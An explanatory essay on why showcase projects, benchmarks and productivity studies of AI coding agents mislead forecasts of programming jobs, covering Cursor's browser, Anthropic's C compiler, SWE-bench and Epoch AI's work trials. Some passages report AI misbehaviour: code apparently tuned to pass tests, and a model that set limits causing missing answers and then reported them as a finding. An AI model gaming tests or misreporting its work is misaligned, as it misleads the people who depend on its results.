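# How demonstrations of AI coding agents mislead forecasts about jobs

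## From what an agent can do to how many people are employed

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects computer code over many steps with little human input. Since coding agents came into wide use in 2025, companies and individual programmers have published projects built by agents, agents' scores on standard tests, and accounts of how much faster people work with them. Forecasters use this material to estimate how many programmers AI will replace. Some also use it to guess how AI will affect other office workers, because programming is the profession where AI has advanced furthest.

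Forecasts of how AI will affect jobs disagree sharply. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned of "an oncoming white collar bloodbath", a phrase quoted at the start of *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the evidence already contradicts the idea of mass layoffs once AI reaches some threshold of ability. Demonstrations and test scores measure what software can do, and productivity trials measure how fast people work. None of these measures how many people are employed, so anyone who uses them to forecast jobs has to fill in several steps between the two.

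### Autocomplete, chat assistants and agents

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and review code, launched Copilot in June 2022. It was the first widely adopted coding assistant to use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Copilot worked as autocomplete, suggesting code as the developer typed. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, developers began to describe problems in a chat window and copy the answers into their programs. With both tools, a person still had to put the code in place, run it and deal with any problems.

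Agents took over much of that. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as an LLM that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to reach a given goal. The model receives a description of the task and outputs an action, such as opening a file, changing a line or running the tests. A program called the harness carries out the action, sometimes after asking the user's permission, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model marks the task complete. To add a feature, an agent might search the codebase for the relevant files, then edit them until the program compiles and the tests pass.

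*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using agents. A synchronous agent, available from early 2025, works alongside a developer who watches and approves its edits. An asynchronous agent works alone for long stretches and returns a finished change. In May 2025, GitHub introduced an asynchronous agent that developers can assign tasks to as they would a colleague. The distinction has since become less clear, because products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run in either mode.

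Most professional developers now use agents, though estimates of how often vary. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by a maker of programming tools, found that 90% used agents at work weekly and 68% daily in May–July 2026. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, found that 37% of respondents used them daily in April, up from 14% in 2025. Stack Overflow also polled students and academics, but that explains little of the gap, since only 40% of the developers it polled used agents daily. The JetBrains survey's later date probably explains some of it, and differences in wording and sampling may explain more.

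Researchers can also look for the traces that agents leave in public code, such as configuration files and co-author lines. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) puts the share of GitHub projects with such traces at 15–19% in mid-October 2025. Robbes and colleagues estimated 22–29% in February 2026 and 32–38% by the end of May. Old projects lower these averages. A companion study, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), found traces in 72–76% of projects started after August 2025. Developers can switch the traces off, so the true shares may be higher. By September 2026, more than 40% of new proposals for changes on GitHub began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), citing GitHub's annual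 activity report, *Octoverse* (2026).

### How a feature reaches its users

Suppose customers of an invoicing program ask for a way to export their invoices to a spreadsheet. Someone first has to decide whether to build it and how it should work, including which columns and date formats to use and whether a junior clerk may export the whole firm's accounts. The team writes these decisions down as an issue, an entry in a shared list of work.

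A developer then takes the issue and opens a branch, a separate copy of the code where changes don't disturb anyone else's work. The developer writes and tests the new code there and saves it in commits, small bundles of related changes that the team can reverse. When the export works, the developer submits a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main codebase. A colleague reviews it and might send it back after noticing that a customer could export another customer's invoices. After the developer fixes the problem, the team merges the change into the main codebase and later packages it with other changes into a release, a numbered version that goes out to users.

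Even then, the feature has value only if customers find it and use it, and the team has to maintain it for as long as customers use it. Tax rules and the spreadsheet program change, and some customer will have 400,000 invoices, far more than the team planned for.

Different kinds of coding tools help with different stages of this sequence. In the scheme that Demirer and colleagues used in May 2026, autocomplete speeds up only the writing of lines. Synchronous agents write across whole files and give some help with commits and pull requests, while asynchronous agents can produce everything up to and including the pull request. No tool in the scheme helps assemble whole projects or releases.

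Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which AI has compressed the execution step. As Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarizes their argument, people still have to specify what to build, verify and answer for what they deliver, and understand the code and the business well enough to do both.

### Five links from demonstration to job forecast

A forecast of job losses that starts from a demonstration relies on five claims, each of which needs the one before it:

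1. The agent can do a programming task.
2. It does so reliably in ordinary work.
3. Workers who use it finish their tasks faster.
4. The firm ships more software, or spends less on the same amount.
5. The firm employs fewer people.

Demonstrations are good evidence that an agent can do a task, since one real success proves it is possible. The claim can still be wrong if a person did more of the work than the audience realizes, for example by writing the detailed specification or stepping in whenever the agent got stuck.

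Reliability is harder to show, because ordinary requests are vague and the code may be old and full of unwritten conventions. If an agent gets nine changes in ten right and nobody can tell which one is wrong, someone has to check all ten. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a remark by Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, that chief executives are especially prone to misjudge this because they can build a quick prototype themselves but never see the 90% of the work that turns it into a product.

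An agent that is reliable enough to be useful may still save little time. Developers have to write instructions, wait, read code they didn't write and sometimes start again. Whether they save time depends on how long the task would have taken them alone, and an expert working in a familiar codebase may not have needed long.

Speeding up one stage of software development doesn't necessarily produce more finished software, because later stages may not keep up. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who adopted autocomplete and both kinds of agent made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Chen and Stratton find a bottleneck in code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Some of the extra code may still have improved quality, which a count of releases doesn't measure.

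Finally, a firm that produces software more cheaply can cut staff or build things it could not previously afford. Total employment falls only if output grows by less than output per worker. To predict whether it will fall, a forecaster needs information about customers and budgets, which no test of an agent provides.

Uncertainty compounds across the claims, so a forecaster who is 80% sure of each of the five, given the ones before it, should be only about 33% sure that all five are true. The effect also shrinks at each step, so an agent that writes code ten times faster than a person may only slightly change what a firm ships and leave its payroll unchanged.

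Firms can also cut jobs on a forecast alone. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large headcount cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. The cuts made in anticipation are real job losses, but they are evidence of what executives believe and only weak evidence of whether agents can do the work.

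### Tasks, jobs and substitution

A task is a piece of work with a result, such as fixing a bug. A job is a set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do and be responsible for. Agents do tasks, so their effect on a job depends on what else the job includes.

On a hypothetical team of ten developers, each spends 40% of the week writing code. If agents took over all of the writing, the remaining work would occupy six people full-time. If checking the agents' code took 15% of each developer's original week, the work would occupy seven and a half. Both figures assume that the company wants exactly as much software as before and can divide the leftover tasks neatly among fewer people, and either assumption could be wrong.

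Economic substitution means that employers use AI in place of paid human work, so that they hire fewer people for a given output. Help that makes a worker more valuable can look identical on a screen. Demirer and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where AI raises what a person produces in an hour, from partial automation, where AI produces the work and a person has to review it. In their model the useful output of a partly automated stage is

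min(*a*, *φh*),

where *a* is the amount that the agent produces, *h* is the hours that people spend on review, and *φ* is the amount that one hour of review can cover. If an agent drafts 100 changes a day, a reviewer has eight hours, and each hour covers five changes, the team gets 40 usable changes. An agent that drafts 200 still yields 40. If the drafts improve so that an hour covers ten, the team gets 80, and the reviewer's hour has become twice as productive. Only when the work needs no review at all, which the model treats as *φ* growing without limit, does the person drop out of that stage.

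An agent can write every line of a program and still make the person who reviews the code more valuable. Tools that only assist developers can also eliminate jobs. For example, if autocomplete doubled each developer's output and customers wanted no more software than before, the firm would need half as many developers. Forecasters need to look at what firms buy and whom they hire to learn which of these is happening.

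### Three meanings of an effect on jobs

Forecasts often fail to distinguish between three outcomes. The total number of programming jobs may fall. Employers may hire fewer beginners, whether or not the total falls. Or programmers may keep their jobs but do different work.

Total jobs and entry-level jobs can move in opposite directions, and this may already be happening in the United States. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported a 15% rise in US software job listings, led by senior and AI-related roles, and a 20% fall in young developers' employment. The two figures are not directly comparable, because listings count vacancies and employment counts people, but they fit a market that is closing to newcomers while growing for everyone else. *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026), a post on the blog Seldo.com, describes the same split between junior and senior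 programmers. Layoff announcements would mostly not show this split. Narayanan and Kapoor point to research in which AI's effect came through slower hiring rather than dismissals, and layoff announcements don't count people who were never hired.

The evidence that work has changed is the strongest of the three. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated that agents had fully written about 47% of the code they produced for work in the previous month. The estimates are rough (the average shares for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%), and only about 22% of developers relied on agents for more than 80% of their code. Senior developers were among the first to hand over the writing to agents. All the respondents had jobs when they answered, so a high share of AI-written code cannot by itself show that anyone has lost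 a job.

### Errors in both directions

A demonstration tends to overstate job effects, because it supports the first claim in the chain and tempts the audience to assume the other four. Old research can lead to the opposite error. A forecaster who relied on a careful trial of the 2022 tools would have badly underestimated the later ones. According to Demirer and colleagues, most published estimates of AI's effect on productivity fall between 15% and 50%, and most concern autocomplete and chatbots. When they wrote, evidence on agents was still scarce and mixed, including a randomized trial from 2025 in which experienced developers became 19% less productive with AI. In their own data, commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete alone, 140% once developers added synchronous agents and 180% with asynchronous ones.

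Findings about bottlenecks can go out of date in the same way. *We are all Product Engineers now* assumes that agents' weakness at review, testing and deployment is temporary. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that better models alone will not remove the need for someone to decide what to build and to answer for the result. Demirer and colleagues say that how far the bottleneck loosens will depend on whether agents write code that needs less review and whether they spread to the later stages. Their paper dates from May 2026, and GitHub's figures show agents' activity picking up around June.

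## Showcase demonstrations of coding agents

A showcase demonstration is a single project that its makers choose and publish to show what an agent can do. These projects reach far more people than productivity trials do. In January 2026 Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding-tool company Cursor, posted that a swarm of agents had built a web browser that "kind of works". The post drew over 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (Goldman, 2026). Goldman also described a near future in which AI takes on entire projects, first in software and then in other professions.

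Demonstrations like this have caused arguments since at least March 2024, when the start-up Cognition launched Devin as the first "AI software engineer". One of the launch videos showed Devin doing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who reviews such claims on YouTube, compared the video with the job posting and argued that Devin had not delivered what the customer asked for, and that some of the bugs it fixed were in code it had written itself. Most outsiders could not run Devin at the time, but Cursor and Anthropic published the code of their 2026 projects, so anyone could try to build and test it.

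### Cursor's browser

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin reported that hundreds of agents had worked on a web browser for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. A browser reads a page's HTML, which describes its content, and its CSS, which describes its appearance, then lays out the page and draws it. It also runs any programs in the page, usually written in JavaScript.

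Lin's first attempts to coordinate agents had failed. Agents of equal rank claimed tasks through a shared file, and twenty of them slowed to the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. They also avoided difficult tasks. Lin then divided the agents into planners, which explored the code and created tasks, and workers, which each completed one task without dealing with the rest of the project.

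Lin's post included a video of pages on a screen, a remark about how hard browsers are to build and a link to the code, but it never stated that the browser worked. Two days later, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code would not compile, meaning it could not be turned into a program that runs. The attempt produced 34 errors. None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly either, and Cursor had not supplied build instructions or a version known to work.

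Lin replied on the discussion site Hacker News, as wilsonzlin, that the system sometimes left the code incomplete but did converge, and added a newer version that fixed the build. By January 19, Simon Willison could follow new instructions and open a working browser window, as he reported in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Google's home page was legible in the browser, but its buttons looked wrong and a huge plus sign floated near one of them.

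Both findings can be right. Lin told Willison in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), an interview about the browser, that agents were allowed to commit code with small errors because waiting for every commit to compile would have held up the other agents. Agents fixed each error within a few commits, but by then there were new ones, so the code could stay close to working for a long time and rarely compile. Lin put the peak rate at about 1,000 commits an hour in *Towards self-driving codebases*. At that rate 100 commits would take six minutes, so the failed builds don't confirm embedding-shapes's suspicion that the browser had never compiled, but they do show that the agents' output wasn't ready to release. Lin later suggested adding an agent that would take regular snapshots of the code and clean them up before release.

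Truell had advertised a from-scratch rendering engine with its own JavaScript engine. "From scratch" was wrong, but so was the accusation that the agents had only glued libraries together. The Hacker News user nindalf found an existing JavaScript engine in the list of outside libraries, along with some libraries from Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started, and concluded that the agents had merely repackaged Servo. Another user replied that the browser took only a few components from Servo, such as the one that splits HTML into its basic units, and used an outside library for two methods of page layout. Lin said that agents were writing the other layout methods, the drawing code and a JavaScript engine, but acknowledged, again as wilsonzlin, that the JavaScript work had begun as a copy of one of Lin's personal projects.

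Ordinary developers don't need to write things from scratch. In a separate experiment, Willison asked Claude Code to build a small screenshot tool on top of Servo, an existing browser engine, and the tool rendered the Hacker News front page accurately. A company that needed to display web pages would also build on an existing engine. Writing a new engine is a better test of the agents, but very few employers pay for that work.

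Some criticism concerned the code's design rather than the build errors. A browser developer who posts as polyglotfacto agreed with Lin that the code was more than a collection of libraries, but called it "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real browser engine. The developer argued that agents should add features by following patterns that human experts have set or checked. Lin admitted that the architecture of the project's first, simpler version was similarly unfit to grow into a full browser.

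Lin later blamed the instructions for both the architecture and the use of outside libraries. Cursor had never told the agents which libraries to avoid, and a later run with an explicit list fixed the library problem. Lin also stressed that Cursor had not intended the browser for outside use and had expected imperfect code. That is a reasonable defense of a research project, but the result still depended on decisions that a person had to get right beforehand. The agents needed no help during the week-long run, but Lin had revised their instructions several times as the project developed.

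### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can carry out. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described a compiler for the C programming language that 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in two weeks. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000 in usage fees. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. It could also build several well-known databases and the video game *Doom*, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried.

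Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, left the coding to the agents but did a lot of supporting work, mostly on tests and other forms of feedback. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, a free compiler in development since 1987, and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to be in the files compiled with Claude's compiler, so each agent could look for a different bug.

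Carlini disclosed the compiler's limits. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, it needed GCC to produce the 16-bit code that starts Linux. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and the demonstration video used GCC's. The compiler generated less efficient code than GCC does with all optimization switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs often broke features that had worked.

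An independent test three days later, *CCC vs GCC* (2026), found that the compiler handled all 2,844 C files in a standard version of the kernel without an error, but the build then failed at linking with 40,784 errors. This failure may not contradict Carlini, since the tester seems to have relied on the compiler's own assembler for those files. The test also compiled SQLite, a widely used database. The compiled database gave correct answers but took 2 hours and 6 minutes to run a benchmark that GCC's version finished in 10.3 seconds, making it 737 times slower. However, a single query accounted for about 98% of that time, and the other 41 operations as a group were roughly 10 to 15 times slower than in GCC's version.

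In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026), who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, examined the compiler's code. Lattner considered the project a real milestone because the agents had maintained a coherent structure across a large system, but saw nothing new in it. The compiler resembled a good textbook design, like one "a strong undergraduate team might build" early in a project, and large parts of it were in effect translations of LLVM and GCC. Some choices seemed aimed at passing the tests, so Lattner expected the compiler to do worse on other programs, and reports in its bug tracker appeared to confirm this.

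Carlini had called the work a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access while they wrote it. Lattner's review shows that this did little to isolate them from existing compilers, since the model had almost certainly learned from those compilers' source code during training. The result still has value, because human compiler engineers learn from the same code, as Lattner did from GCC. But it is weak evidence about whether agents can write programs that have no similar predecessors.

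### One person and one agent

The programmer embedding-shapes was annoyed by the publicity for Cursor's browser and set out to build a rival. Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026) describes how the programmer spent three days directing a single agent, OpenAI's Codex. The resulting browser had 20,000 lines of Rust code and used no outside Rust libraries, although it relied on the operating system's tools to draw text and images. It displayed Willison's blog with the correct layout but one image missing.

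Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million lines by then, or 80 times as many. The ratio overstates the waste because Cursor's browser included work that the smaller one left out, such as the unfinished JavaScript engine. Even so, the two looked similar on the pages that Willison tried. Willison had assumed that a project like this would need millions of lines and an elaborate system of agents, and now concluded that it didn't. Line counts are a poor measure of achievement because someone has to review and maintain every line, so the shorter of two programs that do the same thing is usually better. The reported counts for Cursor's browser also differed, with Lin writing of over 1 million lines and Truell of more than 3 million.

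The small browser also suggests that, with the models of January 2026, direction from a skilled person could help more than hundreds of extra agents. But it is only one project, and embedding-shapes had already seen what Cursor built and what people disliked about it. Even if the finding holds more widely, an employer could take it as a reason to keep experienced engineers or as a sign that one engineer with an agent can replace several.

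### A browser from late 2026

In early October 2026, the programmer Senko Rašić began an experiment with a similar goal, described in *AI is building me a web browser* (2026). Rašić asked Claude to build a browser from scratch to see how a fully autonomous system would behave over time on a large project. Seven weeks later, the browser could display Anthropic's post on the social network X announcing its stock market listing. This looks like substantial progress, because pages on X normally need JavaScript, which Cursor's browser could not run in January.

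The screenshot also settles whether the code compiles, the question that caused the first argument about Cursor's browser. A screenshot can't show how fast a browser is, how many other sites it handles or whether it is safe. Safety is a serious concern because, as Rašić points out, browsers run untrusted code. The agents have changed more than the projects chosen to demonstrate them. Rašić picked a browser because it is complex, but browsers are also among the best-documented kinds of software in the world.

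### Why these projects are easy to demonstrate

Browsers and compilers are hard to write, but they are unusually suitable for demonstrations because they have settled specifications, existing tests and established programs to compare against. A demonstration also needs no users or maintenance, and its makers can choose to publish it only if it succeeds. Ordinary paid work sometimes has some of these advantages, but rarely all of them.

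The specifications for C and the web are public and extremely detailed, and Lin's agents had copies of the web standards alongside their code. Lin chose a browser partly because it was well specified and partly because anyone can see on the screen how well it works. In ordinary work, as in the earlier example of the invoice export, people have to decide on the rules first. Even detailed standards leave some decisions open. When Lin told the agents to implement the standards without saying which parts mattered, they worked at length on obscure features that hardly any website uses.

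An agent working alone needs a way to detect its mistakes, and tests provide one. Carlini wrote that the tests must be nearly perfect, or "Claude will solve the wrong problem". Compiler developers have spent decades writing suitable tests, and Willison has called the equivalent tests for browsers a "cheat code". Companies also test their software, but their tests cover what the program already does, so someone has to write new ones for a new feature. Older systems may have few tests, and maintainers may reject code that passes every test.

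A reference program is even more useful than a test suite, because it can supply the right answer for any input. GCC did this for Carlini's agents. Most new features have no reference program, but when a company rewrites old software or moves it to a different system, the old version serves as one. Lattner expects AI to automate much of this work. Lin's original post describes an example in which Cursor's agents spent over three weeks moving the company's own product from one interface framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The new code passed early checks but, in Lin's words, "still needs careful review". This migration is better evidence for a job forecast than the browser is, because companies pay people to do such migrations.

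Software can fail without consequences when nobody uses it. An agent turned off JavaScript in Cursor's browser while others were still building the engine. This was harmless in an experiment but would have been a disaster in a product. Outsiders can find problems quickly once software is released. According to *CCC vs GCC*, within hours of the release of Anthropic's compiler, someone reported that the simplest example in the instructions, a program that prints a greeting, would not compile on a fresh installation of two common versions of Linux. The compiler was looking for some standard files in the wrong place. It had passed thousands of difficult tests on the machines where the agents developed it.

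Short demonstrations give the least evidence about maintenance. After two weeks, Carlini's agents were already struggling to change the compiler without breaking it, and Lattner asked who would maintain all the software that agents produce. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a longer project, a product with users and regular upkeep, for which agents wrote on the order of a million lines over five months. Three engineers directed the agents, and the team merged about 1,500 pull requests. This is much closer to ordinary programming work than building a browser that nobody uses. But the project began with an empty codebase, whereas many programmers work on systems older than their careers.

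Finally, the public seldom hears about projects that failed. Suppose 20 teams each attempt something that agents manage only 5% of the time. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and that team will publish. Its video would look the same if agents succeeded 90% of the time. Carlini gave more information than most by reporting how earlier models did on the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

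### What a demonstration can prove

A demonstration that something is possible is most useful when people are confident that it isn't. In early January 2026, Willison predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. After running Cursor's browser later that month, Willison wrote that the forecast might have been three years too late. The browser was far from complete, but it was about as good as Willison had imagined for 2029.

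Demonstrations also often come before general use. Carlini built the compiler to find out what models could barely do, as a guide to what later models would do reliably. Rašić recalls that in late 2025 it still seemed strange to say developers could rely on AI for much of their coding, but that by November 2026 most had embraced it. Rašić's earlier test, in which agents build a small game from a one-sentence description, has become easy for the newest models. Anyone who dismissed agents because of a misplaced plus sign or a slow database would have underestimated them.

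Showcase demonstrations don't show how often agents succeed or what their work costs. Carlini thought the $20,000 spent on the compiler was a fraction of what writing it alone would have cost. But that figure leaves out Carlini's time and the cost of developing the test suites and GCC. The saving is also hypothetical. No employer was about to hire a team to write this compiler, because GCC is free and produces far better code.

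Many hobby projects also add software without replacing anyone. For *ClawDOS*, Ricapar had Claude write a coding agent that runs on a 1980s IBM PC, purely for entertainment. It is impressive, but it would probably not exist without AI, so it took no work away from a programmer. A forecaster who counted projects like this as lost jobs would overestimate job losses.

Experts who agree about a demonstration can draw opposite conclusions about employment. Lattner thinks that cheaper coding will probably lead to "not fewer programmers but more software", because programmers became more ambitious after the first compilers freed them from writing machine instructions by hand. Someone who expects mass layoffs could accept all of Lattner's technical review and reply that this time agents will write the additional software too. Carlini's compiler had no customers, so it provides no evidence about demand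 and can't show which of them is right.

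## Coding benchmarks and review by the people who maintain the code

Benchmarks count the failed attempts that showcase demonstrations leave out. Researchers give every model the same set of tasks and publish the share each one passes. That makes benchmark scores better evidence of reliability, the second claim in the chain from demonstration to job forecast. But the best-known coding benchmarks cover only a small part of a programmer's work, and it is easy to misread a score of 80% as meaning that an agent could do 80% of that work.

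### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an issue on GitHub that a human programmer later fixed. The agent receives the issue's description and the code from before the fix. It looks for the cause, edits the code and submits its version. A grading program then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, some to check that the problem is gone and others to check that the rest of the program still works. The fix passes only if every test succeeds, and nobody reads the code. The agent's score is the percentage of problems it passes.

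Before the benchmark came out, 93 software developers screened its problems for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, with three checking each problem. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such benchmarks, says in its guide *SWE-bench Verified* that it also cuts off the agent's internet access and deletes the project's later history, because that history contains the human solution.

Scores depend on the setup as well as the model. When Epoch AI overhauled its harness and usage limits in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one.

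### What maintainers accept

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, would reject changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one on Sphinx, a documentation generator; and one on pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems and said whether they would merge each one. The agents ran on five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

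The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which changes came from people. They accepted only 68%, although the projects had originally merged all of them. Reviewers differ in taste, and many of the rejected fixes were close to acceptable. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to an acceptable change.

Maintainers approved 68% of the human fixes that their projects had already accepted, and METR used that rate as a baseline to adjust for their strictness. If maintainers would merge 34% of an agent's changes, the agent's adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%, meaning that they would merge its work half as often as the human fixes. The automatic grader's scores need no adjustment because it passes all the human fixes. Agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the grader after the adjustment,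 and 35 points lower before it. Also after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

The adjustment assumes that a good change from an agent is as likely to be arbitrarily rejected as a good change from a person. That seems reasonable, but the sample of 47 human fixes is small. By the usual formula for sampling error, their true acceptance rate could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted value of the example's 34% between 42% and 62%. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap itself seems real, since it appeared in all three projects.

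METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the automatic tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of the problems. However, the tests often passed code that maintainers didn't want.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the problem or contained bugs, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection shifted as models improved. Maintainers approved Claude Opus 4's changes barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures involved only code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

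The kind of flaw in the code affects how much work is left for people. A reviewer can send back clumsy code with a short comment, and the agent can probably tidy it up. A fix that passes the tests without solving the problem takes more work, because someone has to understand the code well enough to notice that the problem is still there.

METR did not conclude that agents can't write acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR also expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems. Other features of the study favored the agents, since maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally demand, and the problems were small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average. METR thinks the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI slowed down experienced developers in its 2025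 trial.

The study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more than a year old by December 2026. The study is a good reason to discount a test score, but 24 points may be the wrong discount for current agents. METR found weak evidence that the gap between the grader's scores and the maintainers' was growing, because the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, and in scikit-learn the gap was shrinking.

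### Errors in the benchmarks

Epoch AI has estimated that 5–10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified contain errors, and labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI decided that the benchmark no longer gave meaningful information about models' coding ability. One reason was contamination, meaning that the problems or their solutions had appeared in models' training data.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 of the tasks broken. Experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates overall that about 30% of the benchmark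 is broken.

Most of the flaws make agents look worse than they are. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they fail correct solutions. Some instructions omit a requirement or point toward the wrong behavior. But other tests cover too little of the requested feature, so they let incomplete work pass. The human engineers named this last problem as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI reviewers did so in 4.1%.

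Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. About 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed missing requirements or remembered the original solutions.

The flaws can't account for the whole rise, however. Even if the early models passed none of the broken tasks and the later ones passed all of them, the pass rate on the sound tasks would still have gone from 33% to 72%. Contamination could have inflated that figure too, but a forecaster who dismissed the improvement because of the audit would probably be more wrong than one who took the scores at face value.

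### Tests built from paid work

Epoch AI has tested models more directly by giving them the work of its own staff. The idea came from Anson Ho, a researcher there, who tried to hand over a few regular tasks to AI agents in February 2026. The agents failed all of them. Epoch AI argued at the time that people in other jobs should run similar trials and repeat them regularly.

In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and interactive data tools. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

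In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count the models' work as a failure because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. An employer who relied on that report would have been worse off than with no report.

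In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

The sample is small, with eleven tasks at one research organization, and it leaves out some automation that has already happened. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, scores on the remaining tasks could stay low while AI takes over more of the work.

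The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI assembled 240 real projects from the freelance market. The projects span 23 fields, including software, architecture and video animation, and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The agent gets the client's instructions and files and must deliver a finished product, which human evaluators compare with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

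*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or six projects. Scale AI concluded that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. Less than eight months later, the best agent, Claude Fable 5, had a rate of 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 had 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had 6.3%. The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5, about one project more. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best rate is probably higher now.

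Part of the increase may come from a better test setup. For the newer models, the Center for AI Safety used stronger harnesses, allowed up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent that criticized the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. A real customer could do the same, so the new rate is a fair measure of what agents can do, but the comparison with 2025 exaggerates how much the models themselves improved.

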